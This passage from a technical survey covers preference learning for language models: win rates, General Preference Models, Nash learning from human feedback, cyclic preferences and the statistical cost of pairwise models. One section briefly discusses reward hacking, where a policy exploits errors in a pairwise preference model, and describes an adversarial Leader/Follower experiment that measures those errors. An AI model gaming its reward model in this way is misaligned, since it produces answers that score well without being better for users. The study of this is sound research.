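Both models fit the two observed shares perfectly, but they rank the policies in opposite orders. More comparisons could help decide between the models, since the logistic model predicts that 92% of raters prefer b to a and the normal model predicts 85%. But even the correct noise model would only describe how consistently raters choose between finished outputs, not what chance of a useless answer they would accept in exchange for a better one. An output can lose every comparison whether it is catastrophic or clearly but harmlessly worse.

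Win rate doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, so one absurdly large reward can't dominate it. It sensibly measures how often people would pick one model's answer over another's if they saw both. But most users see only one answer and bear its consequences, so win rate is a less convincing measure of which model they should rely on. Expected reward is closer in form to what these users need, but only if someone has measured how bad the bad outputs are by other means, such as asking raters what risks they would accept.

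*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rejects both rules for a different reason. Suppose slightly more than half the raters prefer one answer and the rest prefer another. Without a penalty, a policy trained on either rule always writes the majority's answer, and a tiny shift in opinion can make it always write the other one. Kim and colleagues want each answer's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first.

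Pairwise data can't fully determine those shares. If half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every comparison splits evenly and nobody ranks B first. Every comparison also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, but then half the raters rank B first. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are consistent with the comparisons and build a policy from that set. They treat a 51% preference as a division between people with stable views. If it instead reflects the same people changing their minds, there is little reason to reproduce the split.

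### Asking people about whole policies

All of these rules infer a ranking of policies from comparisons of single outputs. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, asked people to compare policies directly. They built five simulated driving policies, A to E, and showed people animations of two policies at a time, each in three road scenes. People said which policy they would choose to drive them to their destination, and compared the two on five criteria, such as aggressiveness and risk of collision.

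In the first phase, 50 people compared five policies, and policy C beat each of the other four with between 57% and 75% of the votes. In the second, 41 people compared the original policies with two random mixtures of them. One mixture used policy E 65% of the time, C 31% and the other three for the rest. Averaging the first-phase results predicts that about 42% of people would prefer this mixture to C, but 66% did.

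If this result is right, it counts against SSB utilities as well as win rate, because any SSB utility under which C beats the other four policies must also rank C above every mixture that contains them. The comparison with an even split is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but Bhatia and colleagues tested two mixtures, and the even split did better against C than the other did. The other mixture won 29% against C where averaging predicts 40%, a difference that could be due to chance.

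Bhatia and colleagues suggest that people judge driving on several criteria, and that a mixture can be acceptable on all of them even when each pure policy is poor on one. They assume that averaging works within each criterion and fails only overall. Their own data fit this assumption poorly. If averaging worked for conservative driving, 44% of people would have rated the mixture above C on that criterion, but 71% did.

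The way the mixtures were run may explain this more simply. The simulator picked a new base policy every 18 time steps, and two of the three scenes lasted 80 steps, so the car could switch policies several times in one drive and behave in a way that none of the five policies would. People can prefer this new behaviour to C without violating any axiom about lotteries over complete drives. The two phases may also have involved different people. The experiment shows that it is possible to ask people about whole policies, but it is weak evidence about how they value randomness itself.

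Some preferences apply only to a policy's distribution of answers. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a random digit from 0 to 9. Nobody prefers one digit to another as an answer, so every policy that answers with one of these digits has the same expected reward and wins half its comparisons against any other. A model that always answers 3 therefore scores as well on both measures as one that picks digits at random, although it has clearly failed at the task.

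The proposed remedy is to label groups of samples instead of single samples. During training, each group's score is the average of its samples' implicit rewards, which change as the policy learns because they depend on its current probabilities. If each digit had a fixed reward, averaging could not express a preference for the uniform policy over always giving the same digit. The uniform policy would score at least as high as every single digit only if all ten digits had the same reward, and then always answering 3 would score just as well.

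Group comparisons would also let raters see how much a policy's quality varies, which they can't see from a single sample. They are less useful for rare failures. If a policy writes a harmful answer 1% of the time, a group of ten samples has less than a 10% chance of including one. To learn how raters weigh such a risk, the developer would have to state the odds in words, and the raters would again be choosing between gambles described to them.

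## Models that score pairs instead of single outputs

A pairwise preference model takes two outputs and returns the probability that raters prefer the first. It doesn't need to score each output separately, so it can predict that most raters prefer p to q, q to s, and s to p. The simplest design is to put the prompt and both outputs into one text and train a language model to predict which one raters prefer.

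*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the predictions of a model that scores pairs depend on the order of the two outputs. Shuffling the order during training reduces this problem but does not remove it. The design is also slow, because comparing 16 outputs with each other requires the network to read 120 pairs, whereas a scalar reward model reads each output once. Their alternative, the General Preference Model (GPM), also reads each output once, but represents it with a short list of numbers instead of a single reward.

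### From two outputs to a probability

In its smallest version, GPM works as follows:

1. The network reads the prompt and one output and returns two numbers, (a, b). This list is the output's embedding.
2. A fixed rule turns two embeddings into a score: s(y₁, y₂) = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂.
3. The logistic function turns the score into a probability, so P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(s(y₁, y₂)).

Zhang and colleagues write the rule in step 2 with a fixed skew-symmetric matrix, which rotates (a₁, b₁) by 90 degrees to (−b₁, a₁). The score is the inner product of the result with (a₂, b₂). Swapping the outputs changes only the sign of the score, so the probabilities for the two orders add to 1. Larger versions use 2k numbers per output, in k blocks of two. The model applies the same rule to each block and adds the k scores with weights that depend on the prompt. Once the network has processed 16 outputs, all 120 comparisons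 take only a little arithmetic.

If b is 1 for every output, the score is a₁ − a₂, and GPM reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. If b varies but stays positive, the score has the form u(p)w(q) − u(q)w(p), which is Fishburn's formula for weighted utility, so preferences are still transitive. Preferences can form a cycle only if no line through the origin has all the embeddings on one side.

The lotteries p, q and s from the worked example of skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility need only one block. One choice of embeddings is (1, 0) for p, (0, 0.76) for q and (−0.55, −0.35) for s. The scores are then

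- s(p, q) = 1 × 0.76 − 0 × 0 = 0.76,
- s(q, s) = 0 × (−0.35) − 0.76 × (−0.55) = 0.42,
- s(s, p) = (−0.55) × 0 − (−0.35) × 1 = 0.35.

These give the assumed choice shares of 68%, 60% and 59%, whereas the best scalar fit understated each of them by 12 percentage points.

Embeddings may need to be longer when there are more outputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2K numbers per output can reproduce any set of pairwise scores among K outputs. In their proof, each output's embedding is in effect a lookup table that stores half its score against every other output. The theorem therefore shows that embeddings can represent any pattern of preferences, but not that a short embedding is enough. The versions they tested use two to eight numbers per output.

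They also rescale every embedding to length 1 to keep training stable. This restricts the cycles that GPM can represent with a single block, but a second block removes the restriction. With one block, each score in a cycle of three must be smaller than the sum of the other two. The scores for p, q and s barely meet this condition, since the largest is 0.76 and the other two add up to 0.77.

### Accuracy on cyclic and ordinary comparisons

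Zhang and colleagues built four sets of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers with AI-generated ratings on several criteria. Each set follows a cycle of three criteria, such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. GPM predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly in every set. A Bradley-Terry model trained from the same base model, Gemma-2B, predicted 50.0% to 62.9% correctly.

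A scalar reward model can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so it could not have scored above 66.7%. The test pairs were different from the training pairs but came from the same datasets. The experiment confirms that GPM can learn a cycle when the data contain one, but it does not show that raters have cyclic preferences, because the researchers constructed the cycles.

The results on ordinary preference data are less clear. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a later comparison on a harder benchmark, RewardBench 2, and also tested a hybrid that adds a scalar reward to a GPM score. The table shows each model's average accuracy at its best embedding length. The figures for the original RewardBench come from Zhang and colleagues, who did not test the hybrid.

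| Benchmark | Base model | Scalar | GPM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Gemma-2B | 74.85% | 82.29% | – |
| RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.56% | 91.90% | – |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| RewardBench 2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

GPM has a large advantage only in the first row, and its ability to represent cycles probably doesn't explain that advantage. Each RewardBench item pairs a better answer with a worse answer to the same prompt, and most RewardBench 2 items involve picking the one correct answer out of four. A scalar reward model could in principle get all of these items right. GPM may have done better because it was easier to train, or because of the rescaling and the prompt-dependent weights.

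Choosing the embedding size by benchmark score also favours GPM and the hybrid, because the scalar model had only one version. The hybrid's lead is small compared with the effect of other design choices. For Llama-3.1-8B with four-number embeddings, not rescaling the embeddings to length 1 raised the hybrid's average score from 70.67% to 71.25%.

Huang and colleagues emphasize the part of RewardBench 2 where prompts have several equally good answers. The hybrid based on Llama scored 74.51% on this part, and the other two models scored 73.53%. All the scores on this part are consistent with a set of 102 prompts, which would make the difference a single prompt. On mathematics, the scalar model beat the same hybrid by more than four points.

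### A mixture that nothing beats

In a scalar reward model, the best output is the one with the highest reward. If preferences form a cycle, every output loses to some other output, so a pairwise model needs a different definition of "best". A suitable replacement is a mixture of outputs that is at least as good as every single output and every other mixture, which computer scientists call a von Neumann winner. Germain Kreweras, who first described SSB utility, proved that such a mixture exists for any finite set of options with SSB preferences.

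The proof treats the comparison as a game. Two players choose mixtures π and π′, and the first player scores φ(π, π′). Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the game has a value v, meaning that the first player has a mixture that guarantees a score of at least v, and the second has one that holds the first player's score to at most v. Because φ is skew-symmetric, swapping the players only reverses the sign of the score, so v = −v, and so v = 0. The first player's mixture therefore scores at least zero against every mixture, which means that no mixture beats it.

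The minimax theorem requires φ to be linear in each mixture. Win rates between policies always meet this requirement because they are averages over random draws. When people choose between lotteries, linearity is an assumption about their preferences that may be false.

When three options form a cycle, the share of each option is proportional to the score between the other two. For p, q and s, this gives the following shares, in another original calculation:

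| Option | Score between the other two | Share in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| p | φ(q, s) = 0.42 | 27% |
| q | φ(s, p) = 0.35 | 23% |
| s | φ(p, q) = 0.76 | 50% |

Against the mixture, p scores 0.23 × 0.76 from q and −0.50 × 0.35 from s, which add up to zero, and q and s each score zero too. The sure sum, s, gets half the weight because the preference for p over q is the strongest of the three, and p would beat a mixture without much s.

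As a single lottery, the mixture pays $20.50 half the time, $30 about 22% of the time, $100 about 8% of the time and nothing about 20% of the time. Replacing φ with win rates, using the choice shares of 68%, 60% and 59%, gives almost the same mixture, with 28% p, 23% q and 49% s.

These shares do not depend on how often raters compared each pair, as long as there are enough labels to estimate every score. The scalar fit's ranking of p and q, by contrast, depended on how common comparisons with s were. However, the mixture only ties with each of the three options, and the person would still prefer one of the others to whichever option is drawn.

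### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues proposed training language models towards a mixture of this kind. In their method, Nash learning from human feedback, the developer fits a pairwise preference model and then searches for a policy that no other policy beats. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Because the game is symmetric, both players can use the same policy.

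As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy. The developer looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′ on

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The penalty applies to both players, so the game stays symmetric, but it changes the equilibrium. Suppose the reference policy writes p, q and s equally often and τ is 0.1. The equilibrium policy then writes p about 39% of the time, s about 37% and q the rest. Policies further from the reference can beat it. For example, always writing p beats it 51.3% of the time. The guarantee that no policy beats the equilibrium policy holds only after subtracting the penalties.

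Training finds the equilibrium through repeated play. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, use an update of the form

new π(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − τ/η) × π_ref(y)^(τ/η) × exp(P(y ≻ π)/η),

where η controls the size of each step. An output becomes more common if it often wins against the current policy, and the middle factor pulls the policy back towards the reference.

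Without that penalty, the policy can keep cycling among options, because when one option becomes common, the option that beats it becomes more attractive. The average of the policies from all rounds still approaches the equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues prove this for their training method, General Preference Optimization, with a remaining gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. Using the average exactly would require storing the policy from every round and picking one at random for each prompt. Munos and colleagues show that with the penalty, the latest policy itself converges.

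General Preference Optimization is close to Nash learning, but it averages log-odds rather than win rates. For p, q and s, the two mixtures differ by only about a percentage point. The gap can be much larger when some outputs win nearly every comparison, because log-odds have no upper limit.

### Measured gains

Most tests of these methods use AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. Because such judges favour long answers, the benchmark also includes a length-controlled win rate.

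Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on scores from either GPM or a scalar reward model, using two sizes of preference model and two training methods. After three rounds, GPM had a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled win rate in all four comparisons. In one comparison, the raw win rate was 41.5% with GPM and 38.6% with the scalar model, while the length-controlled rates were 39.0% and 40.4%. The average answers were 3,249 and 1,969 tokens long, respectively. Much of GPM's apparent advantage may therefore come from longer answers.

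Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, report a much larger gain. They sample eight answers to each prompt and use a GPM with three blocks to measure how far each answer beats the others on each block. They rescale the blocks' scores so that none dominates, add them up, and raise the probability of answers with high totals. If the differences between answers concentrate on one block, an automatic control reduces that block's weight and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The trained model reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5%, against 41.9% for a similar method with a scalar reward, and its answers were shorter.

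This result may have little to do with representing cycles, because each answer in a group of eight gets a single total. The scalar model used for comparison also lacked the rescaling by block and the automatic control. A better comparison would give these features to a model with several scalar rewards, one for each aspect of quality. Umer and colleagues prove that their method can reject an answer that improves one aspect at the expense of the rest, but when they contrast it with scalar rewards, they assume a scalar reward that scores that answer higher.

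Huang and colleagues trained policies on their hybrid score. The best version won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, while training with GPM gave 42.1% and training with a scalar reward model gave 40.9%. With a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, the hybrid score gave a length-controlled win rate of 52.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 48.8% for the scalar reward model.

The hybrid's training schedule gives the scalar part of the score more weight at first and the cyclic part less. With the reported setting, the cyclic part has no weight in the first round and only 42% of its fitted weight by the third, when the scalar part has 158%. On AlpacaEval, this schedule improved the hybrid's peak result by 1.75 points over using both parts at full weight throughout, so part of the gain came from relying less on the cyclic part.

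Hu and colleagues applied Nash learning to image generators and reported better alignment with human preferences than earlier methods. They start from general pairwise preferences, but the exact update is hard to compute, so they replace it with a logistic loss on the difference between the two outputs' log-ratios. An output's log-ratio depends on its probability under the new, previous and reference policies. Each round therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons among the previous policy's images, with the log-ratio as the scalar score. The scores can change between rounds, but within a round they cannot represent cyclic preferences.

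Comparisons between the game-based methods are less favourable to Nash learning. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained three small policies on the same 2,000 prompts and used an AI judge to compare them. Nash learning lost 54.9% of comparisons to a method in which one policy answers first and another sees that answer and tries to improve on it. It lost just as often to a policy trained only to produce answers on which several preference models agreed, not to produce preferred answers. The Nash policy had 63 training steps and that policy had 500, so the result may reflect how well each was trained more than the value of equilibria.

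### Where cycles come from

A cycle in pooled data doesn't imply that any individual has cyclic preferences. Suppose three annotators rank outputs a, b and c from best to worst:

- Annotator 1: a, b, c.
- Annotator 2: b, c, a.
- Annotator 3: c, a, b.

Even if each of three annotators has a scalar utility, two of them may prefer a to b, two may prefer b to c, and two may prefer c to a. No scalar utility represents these majority preferences, because they form a cycle. If each annotator chooses one of the six possible rankings at random, a cycle like this occurs in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%.

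The same thing can happen with gambles. Annotators who each maximise expected utility but differ in their attitudes to risk could, by majority, prefer p to q, q to s, and s to p. A pairwise model would represent these majorities correctly, but it would be a mistake to interpret them as one person's preferences. The mixture that nothing beats would be a compromise between people who disagree. A developer might do better to fit a separate scalar for each group of annotators, which would preserve what each group prefers.

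Formenti and colleagues argue that a preference probability should describe a single decision maker's confidence that one output is better, though it can also describe the choice of a randomly selected annotator. Labels pooled from many annotators estimate the probability for a random annotator, so they may be cyclic even if no sensible decision maker's judgements would be.

Label noise also creates cycles. If raters follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly and three outputs have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, collecting one label for each pair gives a cycle about 13% of the time. Counting cycles among single labels therefore overstates how often the underlying preferences are cyclic.

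Reported rates of intransitivity range from below 1% for the largest language models in *Utility Engineering* to 14–19% for people choosing between lotteries selected to test for it. The AI judge in *TrustJudge* had a rate of 15.2% or 4.4%, depending on the method. None of these figures measures how often human raters have stable cyclic preferences among ordinary answers, which a developer would need to know before replacing a scalar reward model. Zhang et al. and Huang et al. tested cycles they had constructed themselves.

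Developers can recognise cycles that come from disagreement by recording who gave each label, because these cycles appear only in the pooled labels and not in any one person's. They can detect noise by repeating the comparisons.

### The statistical cost

A more flexible model usually needs more data. Formenti and colleagues illustrate this with K outputs and n labels per pair. They assume a scalar reward is correct, with P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ) = ½ + rᵢ − rⱼ, and compare two ways to estimate the probabilities.

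An unrestricted pairwise estimator uses the observed share for each pair and ignores all the other pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, its largest error is at most

√(log(K(K − 1)/δ) / 2n).

A scalar estimator averages all the comparisons that involve an output to estimate its reward. The bound on its largest error is

√(2(K − 1) log(2K/δ) / nK²).

For large K, the pairwise bound is larger by a factor that grows roughly with √K. With 100 labels per pair and 95% confidence, the bounds are as follows:

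| Outputs | Pairwise estimator | Scalar estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 25 points | 4 points |

Adding outputs makes the scalar estimate more accurate, because each reward is estimated from more comparisons, but it makes the pairwise bound worse, because there are more pairs that could have a large error by chance.

These are upper limits on the errors, so the actual errors may differ by less. The example also favours the scalar by assuming it is correct. If preferences are cyclic, the scalar has an error that no amount of data removes, such as the 12 points in the p, q and s example. The standard error of a share near 60% falls to 12 points at about 17 labels, so with many more labels, the unrestricted estimate should be closer to the truth. Real datasets usually have one label per pair and rarely have as many as 17.

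Formenti and colleagues present the calculation as a reason to expect more reward hacking with pairwise models, because a policy can exploit whatever errors the model makes. Their experiments examine these errors but do not test whether pairwise models lead to more reward hacking. They trained five GPM-style models on labels from an AI judge and averaged their predictions. On new comparisons, the averaged predictions matched the judge's labels 75.7% of the time. Their error rate was 8% on the tenth of comparisons where the five models disagreed least, and 41% on the tenth where they disagreed most.

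They then trained two policies against each other. The "Leader" answers the prompt and tries to keep the five models in agreement, and the "Follower" sees that answer and writes another to make them disagree. High-disagreement errors, which a developer could look for without querying the judge, rose from 4.4% to 9.6% of all pairs, but the total error rate fell from 34.3% before training to 19.4% after it.

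The experiments show that pairwise models can make many mistakes on new outputs, and that disagreement between models is a useful but imperfect warning of these mistakes. They didn't include scalar reward models, so they don't show that pairwise models are easier to exploit than scalar ones.

### Low-rank models and a separate cyclic part

The √K result applies to a model that learns every pair separately. GPM does not, because its embeddings are short enough that information from one comparison affects the others, as it does with scalar rewards.

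*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model of this type. Each output has a known list of features, and a skew-symmetric matrix turns the features of two outputs into a score. With 4,096 features, the length of LLaMA 7B's internal representation, the matrix has about 8.4 million free parameters if its rank is unrestricted, and about 8,200 if its rank is 2, which corresponds to one GPM block. A scalar reward that is a weighted sum of the features has 4,096 parameters, so allowing one block of possibly cyclic structure roughly doubles the number of parameters in the final layer.

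Lee and colleagues measure how far a policy falls short of a tie against its strongest opponent, after allowing for the penalties. They prove that, for a broad class of penalties including the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty, this shortfall is at most proportional to the square of the error in the estimated matrix. One of their algorithms explores first and then commits to a policy. The bound on its total shortfall over T rounds grows with √(rT), where r is the number of blocks.

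These bounds do not explicitly depend on the number of outputs, but they assume that the features are known in advance, the true matrix has low rank, and the available outputs vary enough in every direction of the feature space. A neural network has to learn its features from the same labels, so the theory does not guarantee that GPM will be equally efficient.

With two numbers per output, GPM also cannot represent an output that beats every member of a cycle. An output beats only those on one side of a line through the origin, and outputs that all lie on one side of such a line cannot form a cycle. Huang and colleagues show that four numbers make this possible for some cycles, but that at any fixed embedding length, there are cycles for which no output can beat every member. This would be a serious flaw if, for example, one safe answer should beat several unsafe ones that form a cycle.

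Their hybrid avoids the problem by adding a scalar reward:

s(y₁, y₂) = r(y₁) − r(y₂) + c(y₁, y₂),

where c is a GPM score. A sufficiently high reward lets an output win every comparison, whatever the cyclic part contains. In theory, the transitive part of an output's score is its average score against all outputs, and the cyclic part is what remains.

For p, q and s, the averages are 0.14, −0.11 and −0.02, close to the rewards of the best Bradley-Terry fit. The remaining cyclic score is 0.51 in each comparison, larger than any reward difference. Like the scalar model, the split between the averages and the cyclic score depends on how common each output is, because the averages do. However, the pair score keeps the information that a scalar alone would lose.

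The theory requires the cyclic embeddings to average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may have learned some of the transitive ranking. The size of the trained cyclic part is therefore not a reliable measure of how cyclic the raters' preferences are.

### Gambles with known reversals

Umer and colleagues trace GPM's scoring rule to SSB utility, but the experiments above use chat answers, benchmark questions and images. None tests a pairwise model on lotteries for which people are known to reverse their preferences.

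GPM does not necessarily treat probabilities the way SSB theory does. In SSB theory, the score of a gamble is a probability-weighted average over its possible outcomes. A bilinear model could reproduce this by giving each outcome an embedding and taking the same weighted average of the embeddings. GPM instead embeds the whole description of a gamble, so its embedding for a 35% chance of $100 need not be the weighted average of its embeddings for $100 and $0. Rescaling every embedding to length 1 would also break the averaging. GPM can therefore represent preferences that violate SSB theory, but like a scalar network, it has to learn the effect of probabilities from examples.

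A useful test would compare GPM with both a scalar network and a model that averages outcome embeddings. The choice of training data also matters. Lotteries p, q and s involve four amounts of money ($0, $20.50, $30 and $100), so there are six scores for pairs of amounts. Comparing p and q with the sure $20.50 gives information about only the three scores that involve $20.50, but the choice between p and q depends on the other three. Even a correct SSB model could not predict that choice without data on choices between other lotteries over $0, $30 and $100.

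Such a test should use only choices. When Loomes and Pogrebna inferred certainty equivalents from repeated choices, most of the usual reversals disappeared, so there may be few cycles for a pairwise model to learn. If reversals instead occur because people judge gambles differently when pricing them, a pairwise model will not reproduce those prices, however large its embeddings are.
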